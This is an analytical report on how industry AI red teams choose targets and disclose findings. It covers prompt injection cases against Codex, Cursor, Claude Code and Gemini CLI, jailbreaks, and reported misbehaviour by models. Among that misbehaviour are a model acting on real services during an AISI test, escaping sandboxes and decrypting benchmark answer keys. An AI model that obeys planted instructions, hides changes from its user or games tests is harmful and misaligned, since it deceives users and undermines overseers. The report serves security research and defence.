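# How industry AI red teams choose targets and what their disclosures reveal

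## What corporate AI red teams do and where their findings appear

An AI red team is a group of people who attack an AI system to find its faults before someone else exploits them. They work with the permission of the system's owner or under rules for reporting what they find. Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic run such teams, and smaller security firms do the work for hire. Some of their findings appear publicly in research papers, blog posts, vulnerability catalogues and system cards. System cards are documents that developers publish with a new model to report its tests and known risks.

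The faults a red team finds can include an outdated component that any web service could contain, a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, or a model that oversteps its instructions without being attacked. A company can be very good at finding outdated components and still learn nothing about how its models behave when nobody is attacking them.

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red team" comes from military exercises. In the Prussian army's *Kriegsspiel*, blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) dates the game to 1812. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) traces the term "red team" to that work in the early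 1960s. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, using independent evaluators who played the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same purpose.

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

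The meaning of "red teaming" has broadened. Fabian and Crisp, who both worked at Google, reserve the term for a full simulation in which the team plays a particular attacker with a particular goal. They call the search for prompts that make a model produce something undesirable "adversarial testing". OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* defines red teaming much more loosely, as people or AI exploring a new system's potential risks in a structured way. Quite a lot of what companies publish as red teaming would not meet Google's definition.

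Critics still think the practice has become too narrow. Majumdar and colleagues object that companies mostly look for flaws in finished models and neglect how people will use them, or whether anyone should have built the product. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint from a security perspective in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, based on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional "cyber" red teams. In every AI paper the team exploited an AI component, but none of those papers reported scanning a target or exploiting its ordinary software. No team in the cyber papers exploited an AI component. The review is weaker evidence about companies than about published research, since Microsoft's team, for example, reports both kinds of attack.

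### The model and the system around it

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of an assistant that works inside the user's web browser, where it can read pages, click and type. The attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to write to the user's chief executive and resign on the user's behalf. Later, the user asks the assistant to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the assistant comes across the attacker's email, treats the instruction as authoritative, and sends the resignation instead of writing the reply.

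This attack is called prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The *model* is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text, including commands to other software. The *system* is the product around it, which here means the browser, the open mail account, the permission to send messages, and any step where the user must confirm an action. The model is vulnerable because it cannot reliably distinguish its user's request from a sentence in somebody's email, but the damage depends on the system. Fabian and Crisp give a milder case, in which a webmail service uses a model to label each message as phishing or legitimate. A phisher adds a paragraph in white text on a white background telling the model to choose "legitimate". The model has the same weakness, but it can only attach labels, so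 the attack just gets a phishing email past the filter.

Companies can repair the model or the safeguards around it. OpenAI did both for Atlas, retraining the model and strengthening its safeguards, but says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to produce something its safety training should have made it refuse. The user is therefore the attacker, rather than the victim as in the resignation case. Companies use the terms more loosely. Microsoft's team, for instance, follows a public catalogue of attack techniques and files one of its jailbreaks under "prompt injection". Anyone comparing two companies' figures for prompt injection therefore needs to check what each one counted.

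### Who employs the teams

Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA sell products that use AI, and their AI red teams grew out of their security departments or work closely with them. Google's team imitates the attackers that the company's threat-intelligence staff see in practice. At NVIDIA, offensive security specialists and data scientists work together to assess the company's own machine-learning systems. NVIDIA's researchers also look at other companies' products. Its *AI Red Team* page lists an October 2025 post about attacks on AI coding tools, with Cursor, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot given as examples of such tools.

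Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of the day, also worry about what the model itself can do. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) covers a year of measuring national-security risks across four model releases. The team judged that the models were approaching, and in places exceeding, undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity and expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology. Its later output has a different focus. The team's web page, *Frontier Red Team*, lists 38 posts, and those at the top concern cryptographic proofs, the origins of a cryptographic standard, the verification of more than 100 open-source libraries, and a service that scans open-source software for vulnerabilities. In most of that work, the team uses the AI as a tool to examine somebody else's software or mathematics. The work is good evidence of what the model can do, and it may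 make the software much more secure, but readers can learn little from it about faults in the model.

OpenAI uses both employees and outsiders for red teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company recruits outside experts, decides which version of a model they may see, and tells them how to write up their results. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and "autonomous capabilities and power-seeking behavior", so models' conduct has been a priority for at least some testers for years. The company also automates red teaming, and *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents a model that OpenAI staff trained to attack the company's other models and do not make available to the public.

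The last group is firms that sell AI security. In *OpenAI Red Teaming*, the consultancy ControlPlane describes its own testing of OpenAI models before release. Mindgard (2026) publishes a guide to AI red teaming for companies about to launch a product. Findings published by such firms also advertise their services. The groups overlap and sometimes merge. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. OpenAI says more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 use them. Google and Microsoft both train models and sell products. Sorting teams by employer is still useful, because the employer decides what they attack and what they may say about it.

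### Four levels of finding

This report uses its own four-level scale to classify the findings by how far into the AI the fault lies. No company uses this scale in its reporting, and a single attack can involve more than one level.

A *conventional flaw* is a software security fault that would exist without any AI. Microsoft's team attacked an AI application that processes video and found that it used an old version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file to make the server access restricted internal resources. The developers fixed the problem by updating and isolating the component. Bugs that an AI model finds in open-source software also belong at this level, no matter how capable the model is.

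The next category is *prompt injection and other faults of AI applications*, which exist because someone has connected a model to data, tools or permissions. The resignation email is one example. NVIDIA's team describes another, in which programmers pass a model's output straight to a Python command that runs it as code, so anyone who can influence the output can run programs on the machine.

A *safeguard failure* occurs when a model produces harmful content, whether after a jailbreak or in ordinary use. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts images and text. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers placed the instructions over an image. Such failures are harder to confirm than a software flaw like an outdated copy of FFmpeg, because the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and people can disagree about whether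 the answer was harmful.

*Misaligned behaviour* is when a model acts against what its developer or user intends without an attacker causing it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing an OpenAI model on a cyber range, a closed network for hacking exercises. According to OpenAI, the model's actions involved real accounts and services outside the range. The task did not require these actions, and AISI considered them unsanctioned. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

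Sinha and colleagues remark that the software itself is the adversary in a case like this, which ordinary threat models do not cover, though the insider threat comes close. They also wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk or showed misalignment only in artificial scenarios. That reassurance now looks weaker, because the July incident began in an artificial scenario and ended up on real services. A government tester discovered the incident through security monitoring during an exercise about hacking skill, and no corporate red team had set out to look for it.

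### What happens before publication

Outsiders learn of a fault only after a red team has chosen the target, found the fault, told the vendor, and got its employer's permission to publish.

Employers mostly control what their red teams test. Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI's internal staff generally first decide what to test, since they see the early results, and that outside experts then refine or broaden the list. NVIDIA's team defines which systems are in scope beforehand, partly to avoid straying into other areas. Microsoft's team advises against trying elaborate encoded attacks on small models that could not decode them. These are reasonable ways to spend limited time, but they mean that a company may have published no findings about a product only because nobody chose to test it.

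Whether a red team finds anything depends heavily on the team. OpenAI had human testers and GPT‑Red attack the same model, GPT-5.1, in the same set of scenarios. The humans succeeded in 13 percent of the scenarios and GPT‑Red in 84 percent. A report based only on the human attempts would have made the model look far more secure than it was.

Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the responsible vendor or maintainer about a flaw privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. When a team tests its own employer's product, it can report the flaw internally, and the public need not be told. For other companies' products, Sinha and colleagues propose that the tester follow the vendor's disclosure policy and the vendor permit publication after a grace period. They also describe a case where the process fell short. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model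 and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Many faults in models also have no known fix, so it is unclear what the finder should wait for before publishing. Sinha and colleagues expect longer delays and more parties to consult, especially where anyone can download the model.

The last step before publication is getting the employer's consent, and outside testers need a company's consent as well. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviews what outside assessors publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and must approve it. The contract excerpts in the appendix require written approval and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, though one exempts research results from publicly available versions. Several assessors have published detailed reports under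 these terms, and OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results. The arrangement therefore does not amount to suppression, but outsiders cannot see what a reviewer removed. There is less evidence of such review at Microsoft. Bullwinkel and colleagues thank the company's "thought leadership team" for making their paper possible, which suggests that people concerned with the company's public image had a part in the release but does not show whether they changed the paper.

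Some findings also receive a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that partner organisations around the world publish one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. The catalogue held about 327,000 records in spring 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). It suits conventional flaws best, and has no obvious place for a failure such as a chatbot answering a suicidal user badly. A working group has drafted guidance on when faults in AI systems should get a number, and CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record the group's view that most issues arise in the applications of models and fewer in the models themselves. Prompt injection does have an entry in the companion list of weakness types, and CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*,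 a page from a Luxembourg security centre, shows 29 vulnerabilities under it.

The number of these records, or of a company's published findings, measures output rather than danger. It rises when a company hires more testers, buys more computing time or adopts a less restrictive publication policy. Numbering rules also raise it. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial for AI companies that find vulnerabilities in bulk, every public disclosure that meets the criteria should get a number regardless of severity. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, the analyst Jerry Gamblin argued that CVE is a naming system and that its growth partly reflects more organisations reporting what once went undocumented. Another speaker, Robert Hansen, said that published vulnerabilities were growing much faster than those that attackers actually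 use. A low total is no more informative on its own, since a company that tests little or approves little for release will also have one.

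## Company accounts of testing their own AI products

Readers learn more from a team's explanation of what it tested and how it chose its targets than from the number of findings it published. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave such an explanation for Microsoft in January 2025. The company's AI red team carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

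Apps and features made up 45 percent of those products, models 24 percent, plugins 16 percent and copilots 15 percent. A plugin is an add-on that connects an assistant to another service, and a copilot is an assistant built into a larger program, such as one that summarises a user's email. About three quarters of the products were systems rather than models on their own. These are percentages of products, not findings, so they do not show where the team found the most problems.

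In 2021 Microsoft's red team mainly tested the security of applications. The company released its AI-powered Bing Chat in February 2023, followed by more products whose models could use tools or act for the user. The team devoted a growing share of its operations to finding harmful content, such as hate speech or material about self-harm, but it also kept testing for data theft, leaked credentials and ways to run code on the company's machines.

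The team could no longer do all this by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations on a prompt, sends them to the target and scores the replies. A model can score replies for hate speech. The team found this kind of scoring less reliable for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, and brought in specialists.

### How Microsoft's team picks an attack

The team describes each attack by its system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. In a prompt injection, for example, a scammer might send an email with hidden instructions that make the recipient's AI assistant display a malicious link. The assistant is the system, the scammer is the actor and hiding instructions in the email is the technique. The weakness is the model's difficulty distinguishing instructions from data, and the impact might be malware on the recipient's computer.

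When planning a test, the team first asks what harm the product could do, given what the system is capable of and where people will use it. It then works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause that harm.

Some attacks require capabilities that a model may lack. Encoded requests, for example, don't work on a small model that cannot decode them. A small model also probably knows too little about biological weapons to need testing on them. Some capabilities create less obvious risks. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

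The setting matters too, because a mistake by the same model could do far more harm when summarising patient records for a hospital than when helping someone write fiction.

In one operation, the team extracted users' private data from an application. It first used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to learn which internal functions the application had. It then planted an instruction that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this route, because the functions and the data belonged to the application.

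Starting from impact works best for harms that somebody has already imagined. The team also explores unfamiliar harms, which it says distinguishes red teaming from running a standard safety benchmark. But the actor in its scheme is always a person, either someone hostile or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The scheme could include a model that oversteps its instructions as a failure an ordinary user runs into, but it wouldn't prompt a tester to look for one.

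In early 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues, from one of the most experienced corporate teams, listed as an open question how to probe for dangerous capabilities such as "persuasion, deception, and replication". Even a good test of whether a model can deceive when asked would not show whether it ever does so unasked.

### Microsoft's five case studies

The review describes five operations in some detail. Two appeared in the previous section. In one, a model followed harmful instructions placed over an image, which is a safeguard failure. In the other, a video application used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, which is a conventional flaw.

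In another operation, the team built an automated telephone-style scammer. The team jailbroke a leading model with a prompt saying that nobody would be harmed, and supplied some persuasion techniques. It then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that the model could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. The failure was in the model's safeguards, since the speech software worked as expected. The operation showed that someone could assemble such a system from available parts, but the team gives no figures on how many people it would fool.

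To test responses to distressed users, testers held long conversations with chatbots while playing roles that included someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended to harm themselves. The team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones. Any bad reply would mean that safeguards had failed in ordinary use, but the team does not report how the chatbots did.

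In the last case, testers looked for gender bias in an image generator. They wrote prompts about people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The review prints four of the pictures but not the counts, so readers cannot tell how strong the bias was. The case also belongs with safeguard failures if a consistently stereotyped set of images counts as harmful content.

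Four of the five cases are safeguard failures and one is a conventional flaw. None is a prompt injection in the sense used here, although the team says it has used hidden instructions in a variety of operations to change a model's behaviour and extract private data. The cases illustrate the review's lessons and should not be read as a sample of the more than 80 operations.

The distressed user and the image generator are the review's closest examples of misaligned behaviour, because neither case needs an attacker. No developer intends a chatbot to give a suicidal person dangerous advice, but the fault lies in the model's output, and the model takes no action of its own against anyone's wishes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when someone has worked to extract it, and they criticise most safety research for assuming a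 hostile user.

Only the FFmpeg case includes a repair. Elsewhere, the review describes repeated rounds of attack and repair that Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through before release, but does not give the number of faults each round removed. It also includes good news, which is rare in this literature. When the team tested the later Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well, even though Microsoft had done the final stage of training only in English.

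### NVIDIA's recurring findings

In October 2025, NVIDIA summarised what its red team had learned from assessing dozens of AI applications before they went into production. It named three findings as the most significant.

One risky practice is running code written by a model without isolating it from the rest of the application. Developers may first allow this so that the model can draw charts, then extend it to calculations or database queries. An attacker who can influence the model's output may then gain control of the application's whole environment. NVIDIA advises developers to let the model choose only from a fixed list of permitted functions, or to run its code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment.

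Some applications look up documents relevant to a user's question and pass them to the model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The application usually keeps its own copy of the documents, and the team often found that the copy had the wrong permissions. Sometimes the application had fetched the documents through an account with too much access, and sometimes a change to the original permissions had not yet reached the copy. Users could then get information from files they had no right to open. The team also found that too many people could add material to these stores. For example, if an assistant searches a user's email, anyone who knows the address can send a message containing hidden instructions. This is hard to fix because the assistant has to read incoming email to summarise it.

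The remaining finding is about links and images in a model's replies. A hidden instruction can make the model include an image whose web address contains text from the user's conversation. When the browser fetches the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server. The security researcher Johann Rehberger publicly described this problem in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's team was still finding it more than two years later. That is perhaps the most telling detail in the post, because the remedy is an ordinary measure, allowing images only from a list of trusted sites.

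All three findings are faults in AI applications. The faulty permissions are close to a conventional flaw, because a search engine without AI could also show people documents they aren't allowed to see.

The team's newest account, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, appeared in July 2026 and covers six months of tests on agents, programs in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. The agents were apparently in-house, since the testers often reached them over an internal network. Four failures kept recurring: agents answered people who should not have had access to them, could run arbitrary commands, could connect to any outside address, and could reach passwords or access keys stored in plain text. Several agents held one employee's credentials while taking requests from anyone on the network.

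Many developers had relied on telling the model to avoid dangerous actions, sometimes with a second model to check its decisions. The testers regularly got past both. Often they only had to say they were administrators or were debugging the system, and one agent responded by writing and running a program that gave them remote control of its machine. Restrictions outside the model worked better. When an agent could not open outside connections, the testers had to do everything through the chat, which was slower and less reliable, though they could still often get the agent to reveal credentials.

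A tester deceived the agent into giving up control of its machine. This may look like misalignment, but NVIDIA's account does not show what the same agents would do if nobody tried to mislead them.

### Google's method

Google has published more about how its team works than about what it has found. In 2023 Fabian and Crisp described six kinds of attack that the team considered realistic:

- prompt attacks, which include prompt injection
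- extraction of private information from a model's training data
- backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger
- adversarial examples, such as a photograph altered so that the model misidentifies it
- poisoning of the training data
- theft of the model itself

Google's report explains each type of attack with a short story. In one, a student gets access to a model that grades essays and retrains it to give the best mark to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". The stories are hypothetical or based on published research, and none describes a fault that the team found in a named Google product. The report's general lessons are that some attacks have no simple fix and that ordinary security measures prevent many others, especially those that require tampering with a model or its data.

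Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, list the same six kinds of attack, but they now consider prompt injection much more dangerous because agents read sensitive data and carry out tasks in several steps. The red team still plays a particular attacker in every exercise, and it may attack only systems that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. It must avoid real customer data and keep a detailed log. It then writes a narrative of each attack for the relevant teams at the company. Outsiders would learn most from these narratives, but the article does not include any.

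Fabian and Rosenblatt say that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and able to act. That fits what Microsoft and NVIDIA report. The finding also partly reflects the team's method, because a team that begins every exercise by imagining an attacker will find unprompted misbehaviour only by chance. This limit applies to one team at Google. The company has a separate team that tests for abusive content, and its DeepMind laboratory does its own research on attacks.

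### The Claude Code exercise

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an internal red-team exercise conducted in February 2026 on Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The assistant took credentials from the user's computer and sent them to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts.

All 25 attempts repeated the same malicious prompt, so the result shows how reliably one successful attack worked but is only weak evidence of how often a new attack would succeed. The same article reports a much lower success rate from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which roughly 0.1 percent of single prompt injection attempts succeeded against the model Claude Opus 4.7. The two results are compatible, because most attacks may fail but an attacker who finds one that works can keep using it. Anthropic concluded that no defence in the model would have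 helped in the February exercise, and that only limits on which files and network addresses the assistant could reach would have stopped the attack.

The article is organised around four risks that Anthropic had missed. The red-team exercise revealed only one of them. Outside researchers reported flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run its own commands before the user had agreed to trust it. Another outsider showed how Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, could leak a user's files through a connection that Anthropic had deliberately permitted. Anthropic fixed both problems and explains how. Customers' security staff raised the remaining issue, that their software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's sealed environment. Four cases are too few to show whether a red team is better than outsiders at finding risks, but they suggest that even a company with a strong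 red team learns a good deal from other people.

Unlike the other accounts, Anthropic's treats harmful actions that nobody asked for as a separate category of risk. Anthropic says its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. The article does not say how often this happened or whether a red team helped find these cases.

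If credentials never enter the sandbox, a model cannot send them out, whether the attempt results from an attacker's manipulation or from the model's own misaligned behaviour. Security controls can therefore limit the damage from such behaviour even when a company does not know how common it is.

### Sorting NVIDIA's 16 posts

The NVIDIA team's page lists 16 posts from December 2024 to July 2026, few enough to sort them all. In the table, "target" means the system the team set out to attack, and "level" means the level of the fault the post mainly discusses.

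| Target | Posts | Subjects | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's in-house systems | 3 | Common flaws in applications; an analytics tool; AI agents | AI application faults: 3 |
| Other companies' products and models | 5 | Codex; Cursor and an Anthropic demonstration; Gemini 2.5 Pro; PaliGemma 2; Llama 4 | AI application faults: 5 |
| No particular target | 8 | Sandboxing (2 posts); stages of an attack; degrees of autonomy; protecting a model's cache; defining red teaming; CVEs; command writing by small models | AI application faults: 5; no level: 3 |

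Two of the in-house posts are the summaries described above. The other, NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, describes an internal tool that used PandasAI, an open-source library, to turn questions about data into code. The testers found they could make the tool run code of their choosing. Because the weakness was in the library, this post could also be classified under open-source software.

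The posts on other companies' products include three from NVIDIA. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports an injection attack on OpenAI's Codex. *From Assistant to Adversary* reports injection attacks on the coding tool Cursor and on a demonstration version of an Anthropic agent that operates a computer. *How Hackers Exploit AI's Problem-Solving Instincts* describes instructions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro pieced together and acted on.

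Two others are harder to classify. In NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, testers altered a picture of a red traffic light until Google's open model PaliGemma 2 answered "go". The image contains no instruction, and the weakness is in the model, but the paper is counted under application faults because the danger comes from letting a model act on pictures that an outsider controls. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* demonstrates commands hidden in picture puzzles and names Meta's Llama 4 as an example of the kind of model at risk. It could also be read as general research, which would move it to the bottom row and make the counts three, four and nine.

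Most of the posts without a target offer advice or a framework. For example, NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides an attack on an AI application into stages. Three posts have no level because they are not mainly about a fault. One defines red teaming, one argues about where CVEs belong, and NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* describes a way to help small models write valid commands.

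Thirteen of the 16 posts concern AI application faults, and none is mainly about a conventional flaw, a safeguard failure or misaligned behaviour. This is partly deliberate. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* expressly leaves out the risk that a coding tool produces inaccurate or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility.

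However, the count covers only blog posts, and the team does more work than it blogs about. A single post represents dozens of assessments. NVIDIA also publishes tests elsewhere. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* reports that researchers from NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera AI studied NVIDIA's own AI-Q Research Assistant in detail and released more than ten thousand records of attack and defence runs. The posts on the red team's page name other companies' products but refer to NVIDIA's own only as "agents", "applications" or "an internal analytics workflow".

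### Missing numbers

None of these accounts gives the number of serious faults the team found. NVIDIA calls its three findings the most significant but doesn't say how many applications had them. Its later post describes what happened when an agent "proved exploitable", but not how many agents the team tested or how many it could not exploit, so readers cannot work out the failure rate.

Information about repairs is almost as scarce. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. The review may have been written without complete records of those fixes.

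Repairs are easier to follow when the fault is in someone else's software. NVIDIA, for example, gives a dated history of a flaw in the PandasAI library. Its team reported the flaw in June 2024, and the library's maintainers released a first fix within three weeks. In November the team showed that attackers could still get around the defences, and the flaw received a CVE in February 2025. The maintainers later added an option to run the code in a sealed container. When the fault is in a company's private code, the public has to rely on the company's own account, such as those Anthropic gave for Claude Code and Cowork.

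The accounts from Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google do not mention any product launch that a red team delayed or stopped. Anthropic comes closer, saying that in April 2026 it judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to ship. But it gives this as an example of weighing a model's abilities against the available safeguards, and does not connect the decision to any red-team finding.

Companies have good reason to withhold the details of an attack that still works, but that reason does not apply to totals. Microsoft could, without helping attackers, publish the share of its products that had a serious fault, the share of those faults it repaired before release, and the number of launches it postponed. Those figures would also show whether product teams must act on the red team's findings or can ship anyway.

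## Reports on flaws in other companies' AI products

A red team that finds a flaw in another company's product has to convince that company the flaw matters, and their correspondence records dates and reasons. NVIDIA's report on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is especially useful because NVIDIA published the explanation for OpenAI's decision to change nothing.

### The Codex report

A developer gives Codex a task in plain language. Codex works on a copy of the project in an isolated environment, then submits a pull request (a proposed change for someone to review) with a written summary. A project may include a file called AGENTS.md, which explains its coding conventions to AI agents. Codex treats that file as trusted.

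NVIDIA's testers attacked Codex through a dependency, a piece of outside code that a project relies on. They wrote a tiny program that printed "Hello, World!" and a malicious library for it to use, then asked Codex to change the greeting. The library ran when Codex built the program. It found a setting that indicates a Codex environment and replaced AGENTS.md with the testers' version. Without that setting, as on an ordinary developer's machine, it would have left the file alone.

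The new file contained instructions written to override anything the user asked for. They directed the agent to add a five-minute pause to the program, skip the requested change, and describe the work as if it had made that change. Codex complied. It also followed an instruction to add a comment asking any AI that summarised the code to leave out the pause, and the pull request summary left it out. The altered program in NVIDIA's report has the pause and still prints the old greeting. A reviewer would have had to read the changed lines to see the pause and the strange comment above it, because the summary gave no warning.

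NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. On July 24, OpenAI asked how much risk the attack added beyond that of an ordinary malicious dependency, and whether reviewers would see the change. NVIDIA replied four days later, citing attacks that use AI to adapt and the limits of reviewing changes by hand. On August 19, OpenAI closed the matter with no changes planned. NVIDIA published its account on April 20, 2026.

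OpenAI reasoned that the attacker in this scenario already runs code inside the project. A malicious library could pause the program, or do something much worse, without involving an agent. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", a rare concession in a published vulnerability report.

The finding still has some value. The agent writes the harmful line into the project's own code, so removing the library later would not remove the pause. The summary, which busy reviewers may depend on, also becomes unreliable just when they need it. NVIDIA claims only that a compromised dependency can now redirect an agent as well as run code. The evidence is one demonstration on a toy program, with no figure for how often the attack works.

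Codex altered the program and hid the change from its user because the attacker's file contained instructions to do both, and Codex had reason to treat them as the project's own. The test therefore doesn't establish that Codex is misaligned. To learn whether Codex hides things unprompted, the testers could have removed the instructions about secrecy and checked whether its summary mentioned the pause, but NVIDIA reports no such run. The test does reveal a weakness in the model as well as the system, since a better-trained model might refuse to deceive its user regardless of what a project file said.

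### One attack blocked, another not

NVIDIA's test of the coding tool Cursor, presented in August 2025, required much less of the attacker. Anyone can usually open an "issue", a public report of a problem, on a project hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The testers invented a data-analysis library and opened an issue saying it was broken on Windows. The issue included a command that supposedly reproduced the error but actually gave the attacker remote control of the machine that ran it.

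A demo of Anthropic's computer-use agent read the issue from a screenshot and ran the command. Anthropic had released the demo with a warning about prompt injection and advice to run it only in isolation. Cursor, which read the issue as text, warned the user and refused.

The testers then moved the malicious command into the installation script of a fake software package and opened a pull request adding that package to the project's dependencies. When the user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, Cursor fetched the changes and installed the listed packages to test them, which again gave the attacker control of the machine. NVIDIA notes that the attack requires the user to have turned on a feature that lets Cursor run commands without asking.

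Cursor recognised a suspicious command in the first attack, but nothing it read in the second looked suspicious. If the testers had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that Cursor was safe against this kind of attack. The post does not include the number of attempts either attack took.

*From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), the slides of the talk, covers more targets, including Microsoft Copilot. In another attack on Cursor, a file of coding rules appears to ask only for secure code but contains further instructions in invisible characters. According to one slide, most "AI" vulnerabilities "require 'normal' ones to chain into impact". The second Cursor attack is an example, since it depended on package installers running code from strangers, which they did long before anyone connected a model to them.

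### The coding agents in 2026

In 2026 outsiders reported many flaws in coding agents. One researcher, RyotaK, says he has found about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*. In September The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* reported eight flaws across seven agents. Each flaw let a project a developer had received from someone else run commands through the agent. Four had no patch when the article appeared.

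Some of the most serious reports concern agents that run on GitHub unattended. A project can have an agent start whenever somebody opens an issue. The agent runs on a temporary machine that may hold the project's access keys, and the text of a stranger's issue then reaches a model that can read files and run commands on that machine.

Microsoft (2026) found a flaw in the version of Claude Code that Anthropic offers for GitHub. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands and removed the keys from its environment. But the tool that reads files ran outside that isolation and could open a system file containing Anthropic's access key for the project. Microsoft's testers wrote a prompt that presented the task as a compliance review and asked the model to cut off the key's first seven characters. This bypassed both the model's safeguards against revealing keys and GitHub's automatic scanner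 for leaked ones. Microsoft tested this in its own laboratory and does not report any real attacks that used the flaw.

Elad Meged of the security firm Novee tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. He attacked each agent in its company's own GitHub project, with default settings. Witts (2026) explains in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that this meant none of the companies could blame a customer for configuring the agent badly.

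Meged found three flaws in Claude Code, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. Claude Code ran 23 safety checks on commands, but only after removing any text in single quotation marks. Meged hid a program in quoted text, so the checks missed it and the machine ran it. After Anthropic stopped the agent from running such commands, he extracted secrets through file-reading commands, which the agent approved automatically.

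His last route is the flaw CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code could fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking for permission. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the site counts requests for certain files as downloads. An attacker could publish files there, use hidden instructions to make the agent request them in a pattern that encoded a secret, and then read the public download counters. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*, says this could reveal an access key one character at a time.

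Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent for developers, had a flaw that let an outsider run commands before its sandbox started. Its list of permitted tools was also ineffective in one mode, because the agent checked the list when registering tools but did not enforce it when running them.

OpenAI's Codex ran twice in the same working copy of a project. The first run could write an AGENTS.md file, and the second loaded that file as its own instructions. NVIDIA's malicious library had overwritten the same file a year earlier, but Meged could instead start from an issue opened by an account with no special access to the project.

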